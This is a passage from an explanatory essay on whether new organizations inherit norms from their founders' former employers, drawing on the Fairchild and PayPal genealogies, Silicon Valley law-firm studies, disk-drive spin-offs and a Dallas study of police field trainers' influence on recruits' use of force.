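| 1986 | 126 | Semiconductor companies | SEMI chart, cited by the Computer History Museum |
| 2007 | 65 | "Fairchildren", with no stated rule | Nuttall |
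| 2014 | 92 | Bay Area technology companies listed on a stock exchange | Morris and Penido |
| 2014 | Over 2,000 | All companies traced to Fairchild's eight founders | Morris and Penido |

Most of the growth up to 1986 comes from the passage of time, because a genealogy keeps companies that have closed or merged and its total can only rise. This probably also explains the gap between Nuttall's 65 and the 126 on the 1986 chart. His figure is so close to the 66 on the 1977 chart that it may well come from there, which would make it about thirty years out of date when he used it. Laws gives 125 for the 1986 chart and the museum gives 126, but the difference is too small to matter.

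Other differences come from what each source included. Morris and Penido counted 31 offspring in Fairchild's first twelve years or so, while Hoefler listed 23 companies in 1971. Morris and Penido combined his articles with a 1995 edition of the chart, and Hoefler had left two equipment makers off his map. According to the museum's guide, more than 30 semiconductor start-ups appeared in the area during the 1960s, and most of them came out of Fairchild. That is a more modest claim than 31 direct offspring.

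The number of descendants rises from 126 to more than 2,000 because Morris and Penido defined descent more broadly. They followed investment and mentoring as well as employment, and included companies from every part of the technology industry. They did not publish a rule for how strong a link had to be. Their total includes Instagram, whose founders had never worked at Fairchild.

The claim that Fairchild's descendants are worth $2 trillion comes from the same method. Morris and Penido identified more than 130 Bay Area technology companies on the NASDAQ and New York stock exchanges and traced 92 of them, about 70%, to Fairchild. They added up the companies' market values on 15 July 2014 and got more than $2.1 trillion. The five most valuable were, in order, Apple, Google, Oracle, Facebook and Intel, and of these only Intel had a founder from Fairchild.

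Google's founders came from Stanford, and the company's link to Fairchild is investment from Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia. Facebook's founders were Harvard students, and its link seems to run through Peter Thiel, who invested in Facebook and had co-founded PayPal. Sequoia had invested in PayPal, and Sequoia's founder had worked at Fairchild. There is little reason to expect a management habit to pass through such a chain. Under equally loose rules, a Stanford family tree would include Google, Yahoo, Cisco and Sun, and much of the $2.1 trillion would also count toward Stanford.

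Morris and Penido compared the combined market value of Fairchild's descendants with Canada's annual gross domestic product. This makes the total sound enormous, but market value is the price of owning a company, while gross domestic product is what a country produces in a year. The total also counts each descendant's full value as Fairchild's contribution, including the work of people who had no connection with Fairchild. A stricter figure would include only companies with a founder who had worked at Fairchild, and would still need an estimate of what those founders would have achieved without it.

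### PayPal

In the late 1990s, Thiel and the programmer Max Levchin started the business that became PayPal. It merged with X.com, Elon Musk's internet bank, and eBay bought the combined company in 2002 for $1.5 billion. *The PayPal Mafia* (O'Brien, 2007), an article in Fortune, described what PayPal's former staff did over the next five years. Three of them founded YouTube. Reid Hoffman started LinkedIn, Jeremy Stoppelman and Russel Simmons started Yelp, and Musk started the rocket company SpaceX. Levchin ran the photo-sharing site Slide, and David Sacks ran a genealogy site, Geni, and a film company. Thiel had a hedge fund and a new venture firm, and helped his former assistant open a restaurant.

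The criteria for counting a company as a descendant are as loose for PayPal as for Fairchild. Roytburg (2026), in *The ‘PayPal Mafia’ built a $1.5 billion fintech pioneer*, lists the companies that alumni went on to "build or fund", and notes that Tesla and Facebook's parent, Meta, were each worth more than a trillion dollars. Thiel was an early investor in Facebook, but PayPal alumni did not start it. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning incorporated Tesla and financed it until Musk led an investment round and joined them. The museum's guide nevertheless names Musk first among Tesla's founders. It also includes Tesla and LinkedIn in Fairchild's wider family and lists PayPal and YouTube among Sequoia's investments, so adding the two trees' values together would count some companies twice.

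In 2007 O'Brien reported that Thiel and Levchin themselves estimated that the group's enterprises were worth roughly $30 billion. Roytburg later described this as Fortune's valuation, which makes it sound more independent than it was.

O'Brien's account gives good evidence that PayPal had a distinctive culture. At open meetings, Thiel showed all employees the company's revenue, fraud losses and spending. Sacks would sit in on closed-door discussions for three minutes and end those he thought worthless. According to Hoffman, people had to win arguments by reasoning and could not appeal to their experience. O'Brien also wrote that recruits who arrived without Thiel's dislike of the establishment had acquired it by the time they left.

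That last observation is close to a claim of imprinting, but PayPal was also unusually selective in hiring. Thiel recruited friends from Stanford, and Levchin from the University of Illinois. They wanted competitive people who were good at mathematics and worked all the time, and they avoided consultants and people with business degrees. Levchin turned down one candidate for saying he enjoyed basketball. He described the process as "self-selecting for people just like you". After the merger, most of X.com's employees left or lost their jobs, which removed many of those who did not fit.

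The lessons they later described were fairly general. Chad Hurley, who had an art degree, said that watching Thiel and Levchin turn ideas into a business gave him insight and helped him see the payoff from working at a start-up. In Higgins's terms, this is confidence. The founders of Yelp and YouTube also learned from PayPal that a first idea may not be the best one. PayPal began as a way to send money between PalmPilots, small handheld computers. Yelp began as an email referral service, and YouTube as a video dating site. Hurley and Stoppelman had seen a company change its product and survive, which may have made it easier for them to do the same.

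PayPal's daily habits carried over less consistently. O'Brien found that Levchin's work ethic persisted at Slide, though he had relaxed his hiring rules enough to employ a former water polo player as head of engineering. YouTube by then belonged to a large corporation, and O'Brien thought its quiet office could have passed for a corporate division. Stoppelman had stopped sleeping under his desk. A family tree would not show these differences, because it would link all these companies to PayPal in the same way, through their founders.

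Money and friendship explain much of the network's growth. Levchin put the first $1 million into Yelp and became its chairman. Thiel invested in Slide, Yelp and LinkedIn, and his venture firm put the first $1.5 million into Geni, where five of the 29 employees had come from PayPal. Roelof Botha, PayPal's former chief financial officer, joined Sequoia and made the first venture investment in YouTube. Hoffman held stakes in more than sixty start-ups. A PayPal engineer with an idea in 2004 therefore knew several rich people who already trusted him, while an equally able engineer elsewhere might have had to persuade strangers. Such connections could produce a large family of firms without passing on any norms.

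The sale to eBay also gave people a reason to leave. Premal Shah, a product manager, stayed on but found himself giving presentations to another layer of managers every day. He left after a year and later became president of Kiva, a nonprofit that arranges small loans. Fairchild's engineers had similar complaints about their owners in New York. In both cases, a larger and more hierarchical company bought a young firm and made its founders richer but frustrated its staff. Some of the spawning may therefore have resulted from the acquisitions.

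Musk shows how far members of the group could differ while their careers remained linked. He had sold one company for more than $300 million before he came to PayPal through the merger, so PayPal did not make him a founder. As chief executive he wanted to move its systems from Unix to Microsoft software. Levchin's engineers objected, and the board replaced him with Thiel while he was flying to Australia on holiday. Musk told O'Brien that he, Thiel and Levchin were "not directly aligned philosophically". He called Thiel's philosophy odd and said he was much less excited than Thiel about the singularity, the idea that machines will overtake or merge with people. He later invested in several of his former colleagues' ventures, but would not let Thiel invest in his.

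### How many alumni founders to expect by chance

As with Baxter's managers, a large employer may produce many founders just because it employs many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm employs 30% of an industry's engineers, and that engineers are equally likely to start a company wherever they work. If 100 new firms have one founder each, about 30 will have a founder from the large employer. But most new technology firms have more than one founder. If each firm has three, chosen at random, the chance that none of them worked for the large employer is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. About 66 of the 100 firms would then have at least one founder from the large employer, and anything from 56 to 75 would be unsurprising. With five founders each, the expected number rises to 83.

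Founders do not team up at random. If every founding team came from a single employer, as AMD's did, an employer with 30% of the engineers would be expected to have alumni at only 30 of 100 new firms, however large the teams were. Staff turnover raises the expected number. An employer with 30% of the engineers today may have employed half of them at some point, in which case about 88 of 100 firms with three randomly matched founders would include an alumnus. A tree that links 70 of 100 new firms to one employer could therefore reflect an extraordinary employer or a fairly ordinary one. Counting investors and mentors as links raises the expected number further, because each new firm then has more people who might connect it to the employer.

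In Fairchild's early years, the base rate of ties to the company among local chip engineers was very high. Morris and Penido note that when Fairchild won its first contract in 1958, no other company in the area was making chips or their components. An experienced chip engineer living nearby in 1960 had very probably worked for Fairchild or Shockley. They also cite Hoefler's finding that all but two of the local chip firms in 1971 could be traced to Fairchild's eight founders. This is roughly what one would expect if local people started local firms.

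The number of firms descended from Fairchild is more surprising than their ancestry. Texas Instruments, based in Dallas, developed integrated circuits before Fairchild and was the largest chipmaker in the 1960s, when Fairchild was second. Yet Morris and Penido found no other Dallas semiconductor company in a standard history of the industry up to 1971. Size and technology alone do not seem to have been enough to create a local family of firms. However, the comparison omits people who moved away. Hoefler's articles mention founders from Texas Instruments at two California companies, Monolithic Memories and the partnership that became Siliconix.

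PayPal's baseline was much lower because its several hundred employees were a tiny part of the internet industry. Chance and size therefore cannot easily account for its alumni founding YouTube, LinkedIn and Yelp. But as with Baxter, people chose PayPal for study only after its alumni had succeeded. If the alumni of twenty equally good employers each started 40 companies per employer, and every company had a one in twenty chance of becoming famous, an employer would have two famous offspring on average. Yet there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the twenty had five or more. People now also speak of Facebook, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI "mafias" (Fortune, 2024), but employers whose alumni founded nothing notable do not get such a name.

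Failed offspring disappear in a similar way. The museum's history states that many more companies failed than succeeded, but a list of firms on the stock exchange in 2014 contains only those that lasted. Hoefler's early articles are more useful here because he also followed the failures. Two of these, Rheem and General Micro-Electronics, had founders from Fairchild, as Intel and AMD did. Rheem collapsed after two and a half years, and Raytheon bought it. General Micro-Electronics made big promises, changed hands in 1966 and then lost more than $1 million a month before its new owner closed the California operation.

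The Fairchild interviews have the same gap as the Baxter ones. Laws explained that the organizers of the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Oral History Panel* had wanted alumni who went on to leading roles in the industry. A fair test would follow everyone who left Fairchild and everyone who left comparable employers, including those who never started a company. Statistical studies of spin-off firms come closer, since they can compare a company's spin-offs with other new entrants to the same industry.

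## Do new organizations resemble the ones their leaders came from?

A family tree of firms doesn't show how they worked, so testing whether new firms resemble the ones their founders left requires fuller records, including records of unrelated firms for comparison. American law firms have unusually good records of this kind. For decades they have listed their lawyers and practice areas in the annual Martindale-Hubbell Law Directory, so researchers can see who founded a firm and where the founders had worked before.

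The sociologist Damon Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, used the directories to follow every law partnership in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996, as their number grew from six to 209. Associates at these firms were salaried lawyers, most of whom came straight from law school. After several years, the firm either made an associate a partner, with a share of the ownership and profits, or expected the associate to leave. The name partners, whose surnames made up the firm's name, had the most power.

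### Which new law firms lasted

Of the 513 partnerships that existed during those fifty years, Phillips classed 137 as offspring because at least one founder had worked at another Silicon Valley firm within the previous three years. During their first six years, these firms failed at a rate about 38% lower than that of similar firms without a local parent. General experience does not explain the difference, since the offspring's founders were slightly younger on average. A parent firm's own failure rate, however, rose about fourfold just after one of its lawyers left to start another firm, and took many years to come down again. Phillips found no clear sign that firms already at high risk of failure produced more offspring.

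Better survival is weak evidence of inherited norms, because a partner who leaves often takes clients along, and clients will keep a firm going whatever its habits. The directories do not list clients, so Phillips could not fully separate their effect from that of routines, a firm's regular ways of working. He found that offspring whose parent had recently failed were about twice as likely to fail in a given year, and suggested that they had inherited bad routines. But people who leave a failing firm also have fewer clients to bring, which could also explain the finding.

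Clients are a harder way to explain the effect of the parent firm's size. Lower-ranked founders did better if they came from a large firm, but name partners from large firms did worse, even though they should have had excellent clients. Phillips argued that these partners also brought the habits of a big bureaucracy to new firms that typically started with about three lawyers.

Nineteen of the offspring had founders from more than one local firm. These seemed to fail more often than the rest, although the estimate is very uncertain with so few cases. Phillips expected this, because founders who have learned different ways of running a firm must first agree on one. If he is right, the firms that copy a single parent last longest and produce the next generation. An industry could then become more uniform even if nobody thought the shared norms were good. Phillips compared the process to inbreeding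 in a small population.

### Whether women could become partners

Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, used the same directories to study one norm, whether a firm made women partners. This norm was a good choice because founders worry mainly about keeping the firm alive and think less about whom they will promote years later, so a resemblance between parent and offspring is less likely to be deliberate. None of the firms had a woman associate before 1963, so he examined the 421 firms founded from then on, 134 of which were offspring.

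For each offspring firm, Phillips examined the founder's old firm from its first year to the year the founder left. He calculated the share of those years in which the old firm had at least one woman partner and, separately, the share in which it had at least one woman associate. He then followed the new firm until it first had a woman partner, and estimated how the old firm's history changed the chance of this happening in any given year.

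One of his examples shows why he used the whole history. A lawyer joins a firm in its year 15 and leaves in year 20 to found another. If the old firm made a woman partner in year 5 and she stayed, it has had a woman partner for 15 of its 20 years, a score of 0.75. If she left in year 10, the score is 0.25, and the founder never worked with her. But any working practices that had helped her become a partner may have remained, and the founder could have learned them. About a quarter of the sample had founders who had never worked beside a woman partner, although their old firm once had one.

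Founders from firms with a longer history of women partners were more likely to have a woman partner in their own firms. Among founders whose old firms had the same history of women partners, those from firms with a longer history of women associates were less likely to have one. Phillips estimates that each additional tenth of the old firm's life with a woman partner multiplied the new firm's yearly rate of appointing its first woman partner by about 2.4, while each additional tenth with women associates roughly halved that rate.

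Women lawyers had the worst prospects at new firms whose founders came from firms that had employed women for many years but never made one a partner. Their prospects were better if the founder's old firm had employed no women at all. Phillips argues that people at firms with women only in junior posts had grown used to seeing them there and had working practices that kept them there, while people at firms without women had no such pattern to repeat.

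He also compared the offspring with new firms that had no local parent. Overall, the offspring were as likely as the unrelated firms to have a woman partner. But they were more likely to appoint one if their parents had had women partners, and less likely if their parents had employed women associates for more than a quarter of the parents' existence. Offspring whose parents had neither did not differ from the unrelated firms.

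### How far to trust the result

Selection could explain the pattern, since lawyers who favour promoting women may look for employers that already do it. Phillips therefore recorded how many of the old firm's partners and associates were women in the year the future founder arrived. Founders who had joined firms with more women partners did later appoint more women, so there was probably some selection, but the rest of the old firm's history still made a difference after he adjusted for this. On average, only about 1% of partners were women when the founders joined, so few founders can have chosen an employer for its women partners. It also means that the adjustment depends on very few people.

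Clients could also make a new firm resemble its founder's old one. Elite law firms promote more women when their corporate clients have women in senior posts, and a founder who takes such clients along would face the same pressure to promote women in the new firm. But the link between old and new firms was strongest for former associates, who usually have the fewest clients to take. Phillips calculated that it was about three times as strong for them as for former partners.

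A more serious weakness is the small number of cases. Only 18 of the 134 offspring had appointed a woman partner by 1996, and Phillips's models used about thirty variables to explain when those 18 appointments happened. Some of the resulting estimates are too large to be credible. Taken literally, they imply that a founder whose old firm had always had a woman partner would appoint one at more than 7,000 times the rate of a founder whose old firm never had, if the two old firms had the same record on associates.

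For a more typical parent, the two large effects nearly cancel. If the old firm had both women partners and women associates for half of its life, the new firm's estimated rate is about twice that of a firm whose parent had neither. Very large effects in opposite directions are a common sign that the sample is too small for the model. The comparison with unrelated firms is somewhat more reliable, because about 51 of the 421 firms appointed a woman partner. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size, but even the direction needs to be confirmed in another set of firms.

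Phillips also inferred, rather than observed, the routines that are supposed to connect the two firms. He drew on research into how law firms promote people. Flexible hours can help women with children compete for partnership if they still work the same total hours. Part-time posts often hurt their chances, because firms do not adjust the billed hours they expect from future partners. Some firms with generous family policies had the worst records of promoting women. A well-meaning founder who copies the old firm's parental leave policy may therefore end up with a similar record of promoting women.

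His indirect check on the routines gave mixed results. He measured how closely the new firm copied the old one by comparing their ratios of associates to partners, since this ratio reflects much of how a law firm divides its work. The influence of the old firm's women partners was weaker in new firms with a very different ratio, as expected if the promotion pattern comes with a wider set of working practices. He found no reliable difference of this kind for the influence of women associates.

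### How a norm gets from one firm to another

The simplest way to carry a norm is to copy a procedure. A new firm soon needs a pay scale, a way of assigning work and a leave policy, and founders short of time will probably use the ones they know. Phillips expected former associates to copy the most. They have usually worked at only one firm and had no say in how it was run, while partners have compared and debated the alternatives. Associates also have less standing with clients, so they gain more if their new firm resembles an established one.

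Phillips's earlier work complicates this explanation. He expected higher-ranked founders to take more of the old firm's routines with them, and he found that firms founded by name partners were closest to their parent firms in their areas of law and ratio of associates to partners. He later suggested that former partners keep the routines that concern clients, while former associates keep those that concern daily work. This may be true, but the ratio of associates to partners also measures how a firm organizes daily work. Both papers use the same firms, so they do not settle whether senior or junior people transfer routines better. People are probably best at copying the parts of an organization that they saw for themselves. For an associate, these would include how partners hand out work but not how they divide the profits.

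A founder can also bring former colleagues. Senior people often take junior staff with them when they leave, and a group that already shares expectations can pass them on to newcomers without a written policy. But this makes a resemblance between the two firms harder to interpret, because if most of the new firm's staff came from the old one, they may just be carrying on as before. The evidence that a norm has transferred would be stronger if recruits from elsewhere adopted it and it survived after the original group left.

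Founders have the authority to make other people follow a practice, and they usually know how the parts of a business fit together. An employee hired from a competitor may know only one department and may prefer to keep valuable knowledge private. The first managers who returned to General Motors from NUMMI lacked a founder's authority.

Leaders can also reproduce their old organization more easily if it still exists. Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, examined what happened to disk-drive makers' knowledge after the companies left the industry. They found that other firms' ability to use a company as a template was critical to reproducing what it knew. A founder who forgets how the old firm handled a problem can ask a friend who still works there, but only while the firm is in business. The study covered technical knowledge, some of which survives in public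 documents, so unwritten norms may depend even more on the old firm's survival.

### Presidents who came from other colleges

Unlike founders, hired leaders join an organization that already has norms. Kraatz and Moore (2002), in *Executive migration and institutional change*, studied hired leaders at American liberal arts colleges in the 1970s and 1980s. These colleges traditionally taught subjects such as literature, history and physics. Professional programmes, which prepare students for a particular occupation, were controversial there. A college was more likely to adopt such programmes if its president had recently come from a college that already had them.

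This pattern fits the idea that presidents carried a model from one employer to the next, as John Doerr did with OKRs. But the colleges were also more likely to adopt professional programmes under presidents who had recently come from lower-status colleges. This suggests that presidents brought assumptions as well as experience of particular programmes. A president from a less prestigious college may have had a broader idea of what a respectable college could teach, or been less attached to the traditional idea.

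However, the trustees who appoint a president may already want the change. *Exploring the Limits of the New Institutionalism* (Kraatz and Zajac, 1996) followed 631 private liberal arts colleges from 1971 to 1986, as practical pressure on them to change grew. It found little support for theories that expect such organizations to resist change and imitate one another. A college that was short of students might have hired a president with experience of professional programmes because it had already decided to offer them.

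In that case the president's background would still matter, since a college that wants a business programme benefits from hiring someone who has run one, but it would not be the source of the change. The evidence of influence would be stronger if colleges with similar finances and similar shortlists had developed differently depending on whom they chose. A new programme is also easier to see than a new norm, and a college can open a business department without changing how its historians and physicists work.

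### Inherited know-how

Most statistical research on new companies and their founders' former employers concerns technical ability, which is easier to measure than norms. Between 1977 and 1997, former employees of disk-drive makers founded 40 spin-offs (new companies in their former employer's industry), about a quarter of all entrants in that period. A good measure of a disk-drive maker's technical know-how is how much data its drives hold per square inch, as a fraction of what the best drive of the same diameter holds. A company with the best drive in every diameter it makes scores 1.

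The spin-offs of more advanced parents made more advanced drives, and the link lasted beyond their first year. After adjustment for factors such as age, sales and year of entry, about 15% of a difference between two parents reappeared between their spin-offs, a share called transmission. If one parent scored 0.9 and another 0.5, their spin-offs would differ by about 0.06 on average. Transmission was about 11% for a company's record of entering the market early with new sizes of drive. It was clearly above zero in this industry, but most of the difference between parents did not reappear in their spin-offs.

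Some of this resemblance may not come from learning. An advanced company can attract better engineers, who would have made good drives wherever they had trained. Spin-offs were also more advanced than start-ups whose founders came from outside the industry, and more likely to survive than other new entrants. But their founders, who had all held senior jobs at their old companies, may also have been unusually able.

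These figures are not reliable estimates for norms. A founder keeps a good recording technique because it stores more data, and customers soon notice if it doesn't. Competitors have the same reason to adopt it, so two companies may use the same technique even if no one has worked at both. The effects of a norm about promotion, secrecy or working hours can take years to appear, and founders may not realize they have a choice. This could make norms more persistent than know-how, as the evidence from law firms suggests. But norms may also disappear more easily, since a founder can quickly drop an old employer's rule about meetings and still make the same disk drive.

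### Founders who left because they disagreed

The disk-drive makers most likely to lose people to new firms were strong in one area and weak in another. Some, for example, had advanced technology but were slow to bring new sizes of drive to market. Their engineers may have left because they saw opportunities that their employers were not taking. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) reviews evidence from several industries and concludes that disagreements are often central to the decision to leave and start a rival firm.

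Economic theories had ignored these disagreements, partly because they are surprisingly hard to model. Klepper and Thompson pointed out that rational people who talk to each other should not go on disagreeing. If two managers trust each other's judgement, each should treat the other's opinion of a product as evidence, and if they start with the same assumptions and keep talking, their views should converge. But managers don't always start with the same assumptions or tell each other everything they know. Career imprints could be one source of differing assumptions, since people who learned their work at different companies may find different parts of the same argument obvious.

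Klepper and Thompson (2010), in *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs*, developed a fuller theory in which strategic disagreements cause people to leave and found new firms. Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit*, had already tested a theory of this kind on the American car industry, using the origin, location and years of production of every firm that entered it between 1895 and 1966. He traced the industry's concentration around Detroit to four early successes there. His data are evidence about why new firms appear and survive, but they include nothing about whether a founder ran the new factory like the old one.

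Under this theory, a founder who leaves over a disagreement should build a firm that differs from the old one on the disputed point, but has no particular reason to change its other norms. The Venture Law Group in Silicon Valley is an example. According to press reports that Phillips cites, Craig Johnson left Wilson Sonsini, the leading local law firm, partly because he wanted to change how it organized work, promoted people to partner and shared profits. But his new firm's clients noticed no difference in how its lawyers dealt with them. Intel is a similar case, since its founders kept much of Fairchild's technology but avoided its mistakes.

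Founders may copy some of a former employer's practices and reverse others, which makes inheritance hard to detect by counting similarities. Suppose there are twenty yes-or-no practices, each followed by half the firms in an industry. A founder copies six from the old firm, reverses two that caused a quarrel there, and chooses the other twelve independently. About six of those twelve will match by chance, so the two firms will agree on about twelve of the twenty. Two unrelated firms would agree on ten on average, and about a quarter of unrelated pairs would agree on twelve or more. A researcher who compared only these two firms would therefore have no good evidence of inheritance, even though the founder's old job determined eight of the new firm's practices.

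A researcher who first finds out what a founder and the former employer quarreled about could then look for differences between their firms on the disputed practices and similarities on the rest. Founders' own accounts are a risky source, because a successful founder can easily recast a personal conflict or a missed promotion as a disagreement of principle. Letters, minutes and press reports from the time of the departure are safer.

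Disagreement also affects who becomes a founder. People who are happy with how their employer works have less reason to leave, so founders may be among the alumni who accepted its norms least. Staff who stay, or who take jobs at other established firms, could hold those norms more strongly but have less power to reproduce them. Phillips made a related point about law firms, where partners usually leave because they disagree with how the firm is run, while associates leave for many reasons, including dismissal. This may also explain why the old firm's record on women had less influence on former partners.

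Thompson and Chen note in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* that people have often founded firms to continue with an old idea that their employer was giving up. In their model, a team of managers uses one technology and is considering another of unknown value. Managers who disagree strongly enough with their colleagues leave to start a firm, which may use either technology.

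A new firm may differ from its parent because the parent has changed. For example, staff who joined a small, informal company may leave when it grows and introduces ranks and approvals, and then start another small, informal company. The new firm would look like a rejection of its parent, although its founders had kept the norms they learned there. A fair comparison therefore has to use the parent as it was when the founders worked there. Phillips did this by ending each old firm's history in the year the founder left, and he found that the last part of that history had more influence than the early years.

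## Early trainers and advisers: police recruits and young scientists

Phillips could only partly allow for the fact that lawyers choose their employers, but new police officers in Dallas do not choose who trains them. After the police academy, each recruit patrols with an experienced colleague, called a field training officer, assigned by the department. In *The Effect of Field Training Officers on Police Use of Force*, Adger, Ross and Sloan used these assignments to test whether recruits whose trainers had often used force went on to use more of it themselves. Adger, Ross and Sloan (2023) described the method in detail in an earlier version of the study, and the American Economic Review (2026) published the final version in May.

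Police use of force is a good subject for studying norms because officers have a lot of discretion once they arrive at a call. One officer may keep talking to an angry man whom another might take to the ground, and both may believe they are following the rules.

### How Dallas assigns trainers

Dallas police recruits spend at least 36 weeks at the academy and then about six months in field training. The department assigns each recruit to one of seven divisions based on staffing needs. Commanders there pair the recruit with a trainer, and they told Adger and colleagues that they don't consider recruits' characteristics or academy results when choosing the trainer.

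Trainers were not assigned by lottery, so Adger and colleagues checked whether the assignments were effectively random. If commanders gave tough trainers to recruits with earlier police experience, for example, a recruit's background would help to predict the trainer's record. Among recruits who joined the same division in the same year, sex, race, age, education, earlier police work and previous courses together barely predicted how much force the trainer had used. Chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong more than half the time.

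Field training has four phases. The first three last seven weeks each, each with a different trainer. In the fourth, which lasts three weeks, the recruit returns to the first trainer for a final evaluation. Recruits mostly watch at the start, and later lead the response to a call while the trainer observes. They then spend a year on probation, and must ride with a more experienced partner of their choice for the first six months. Adger and colleagues measured the first trainer's influence rather than this partner's, because recruits may pick a partner who already thinks as they do.

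The department had kept no list of past pairings, so Adger and colleagues reconstructed them from dispatch records by finding the senior officer who most often arrived at calls with each recruit. Trainers earn overtime for writing evaluations, and 390 of the 411 pairings in the 2023 version matched the overtime records. Leaving out the other 21 barely changed the results.

### Measuring a trainer's earlier use of force

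An officer in a dangerous district will use force more often than one in a quiet district, even if both would react the same way to the same situation. Adger and colleagues therefore used emergency call records from 2013 to 2019 to compare trainers on similar calls, adjusting for patrol area, call type and urgency, number of officers present and time. For each pairing, they used only calls that the trainer had answered before meeting the recruit, so the recruit could not have affected the trainer's record. Force included takedowns, batons, Tasers and pointing a gun at someone, but not handcuffing a person who cooperated.

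Officers use force on only about 1.2 of every 1,000 calls, which makes any one trainer's record partly a matter of luck. A trainer who had answered 2,000 calls would have about 2.5 incidents on average, and a single extra incident would raise the rate by 40% of the average. Adger and colleagues dealt with this by moving each trainer's rate towards the average, and by more when they had fewer calls to go on. They multiplied the trainer's difference from the average by

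A / (A + W/N)

where A is the variance between trainers, W is the variance from call to call for the same trainer, and N is the number of calls. If luck accounts for as much variation as real differences do, W/N equals A and the trainer keeps half of the measured difference. With four times as many calls, the trainer keeps 80% of it.

Even after this correction, trainers varied a great deal in how often they used force. In the 2023 version, the standard deviation was 0.17 percentage points, or 138% of the average rate. A trainer one standard deviation above average had used force on roughly 3 calls in 1,000.

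### What happened to the recruits

In the 2023 version, recruits whose first trainer was one standard deviation more forceful were 12% more likely to use force on a given call after training, or about 1.5 extra incidents per 10,000 calls. This estimate compares recruits on similar calls. Without that adjustment, the increase was 16%, which may be just as relevant, since a trainer could also influence which kinds of calls a recruit takes.

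The final version covers 521 recruits and about 1.2 million calls. *Police recruits learn a lot from their field training officers*, an article from Northeastern University, where Ross works, puts the increase at 14% to 18%. The article attributes this to trainers with even a slightly higher tendency to use force, but "slightly" understates the difference, because a trainer one standard deviation above the average uses force more than twice as often as the average trainer.

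In the 2023 version, recruits with more forceful trainers used more force in every six-month period for two and a half years. After that the difference seemed to shrink, although few recruits had served long enough to make this certain. According to Northeastern University, the trainers' influence in the final version lasted throughout the period the data covered. But Adger and colleagues give estimates for shorter periods, which work out at about 18% for the first year after training and 17% for the first two years, compared with about 14% for the whole period. The influence therefore probably weakened later on.

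The result is unlikely to be due to recruits quitting. According to the final version, 67 left within two years, and they had much the same trainers as those who stayed.

When Adger and colleagues estimated the influence of all three trainers together, only the first made a detectable difference, and the estimates for the second and third were close to zero. This fits Tilcsik's view that people are most open to influence at a transition, when they look to others for cues. But the first trainer also spends ten weeks with the recruit, against seven for each of the others, and carries out the final evaluation. The three extra weeks seem too few to explain the difference. The evaluation might matter more, since recruits who know who will judge them have a reason to copy that person.

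For the 2023 version, Adger and colleagues checked whether luck could explain the 12% estimate. They replaced each recruit's real trainer with a randomly chosen officer from the same division, and repeated this 1,000 times. In 80 of the runs, the randomly chosen officers appeared to have at least as large an effect as the real trainers, so luck was still a possible explanation. The final version has more recruits and a more precise estimate, which makes luck less likely.

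Holz, Rivera and Ba (2023), in *Peer Effects in Police Use of Force*, studied officers whom a lottery had put through the police academy together. When one of them was injured on duty, the others became 7% more likely to use force over the next week, but the change soon faded. A peer's injury and a few weeks with a trainer can have effects of similar size at first, but the trainer's effect lasts far longer.

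### Other explanations for the Dallas result

Trainers who used more force also made more arrests, so they might have been teaching recruits to police more actively in general. Their influence on recruits' use of force remained when Adger and colleagues adjusted for the trainers' arrest rates, response times and time spent on each call, and also when they adjusted for the trainers' age, race and sex.

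Recruits with more forceful trainers also made 3% to 5% more arrests for minor offences, and 3% to 7% more arrests that prosecutors did not pursue, but no more arrests for serious crimes. Ross told Northeastern University that trainers seem to pass on "the more marginal types of force". Researchers cannot tell from the records which individual incidents were justified.

The trainer's influence was at least as large among recruits who had not been present at an incident involving force during training as among the quarter or so who had, so seeing force used probably doesn't explain why recruits used more of it. Those who hadn't seen it must have learned from how the trainer talked about the job or handled people on ordinary calls. Ross spoke to officers with thirty years' service who could still repeat their trainer's one-liners.

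The officers recruits worked with after training explain at most part of the effect. Recruits seldom worked with their old trainers again, and excluding the calls they answered together changed the result little. When Adger and colleagues adjusted for the officer each recruit worked with most often after training, the estimate fell from 12% to about 9%. This adjustment may remove some of the trainer's real influence, because a forceful trainer may lead a recruit to seek out forceful partners.

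Differences in reporting are harder to rule out. A careful trainer might teach recruits to write up incidents that other officers leave out, and those recruits would appear to use more force. But commanders said that officers who fail to report force face severe penalties, and supervisors check reports against camera footage. The length of trainers' reports did not explain the result either. When Adger and colleagues limited their analysis to incidents in which an officer had used a gun, Taser or chemical spray, which would be hard to hide, they found a similar pattern. However, 70% of the force records lacked the type of force, so this check rests on a small part of the evidence.

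Adger and colleagues conclude that recruits learn from their trainers how to judge when force is appropriate, which Higgins would call cognition. Call records contain only what officers did, so the recruits' beliefs are an inference, but this explanation fits the evidence better than the alternatives do.

### Young scientists and their advisers' patents

Unlike Dallas recruits, young scientists choose who trains them. After their doctorate, life scientists often spend a few years as postdoctoral researchers in the laboratory of a senior scientist, their adviser, before running their own.

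Liu and colleagues call this kind of choice "partially deliberate matching". A young biologist may choose an adviser for the research topic and the city, and then spend years exposed to the adviser's attitude to commercial work, which played no part in the choice.

Liu and colleagues tested this by studying patenting, using data that tracked academic biomedical scientists through their training and professional work. Patenting is a useful sign of a scientist's attitude to commercial work because an academic can have a full career without it. The method depends on young scientists not having chosen advisers because of the advisers' patents. Liu and colleagues used both qualitative evidence and statistics to support a causal interpretation.

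The assumption is hard to confirm. People describing their careers decades later may have forgotten what they wanted at 28, or may prefer to remember scientific reasons. A scientist could also have chosen a topic for its commercial promise and mentioned only the topic.

Even if advisers had no influence, scientists could resemble their advisers in how readily they patent because of the topics they chose. Imagine 100 young scientists in a field close to medicine, 80 of whom join patenting advisers, and 100 in a more abstract field, 20 of whom do. Suppose 40% of the first group and 10% of the second will eventually patent, whoever advises them. Of the 100 scientists with patenting advisers, 34 will patent (32 from the medical field and 2 from the abstract one), compared with 16 of the 100 with other advisers, so patenting advisers would appear to more than double the patenting rate.

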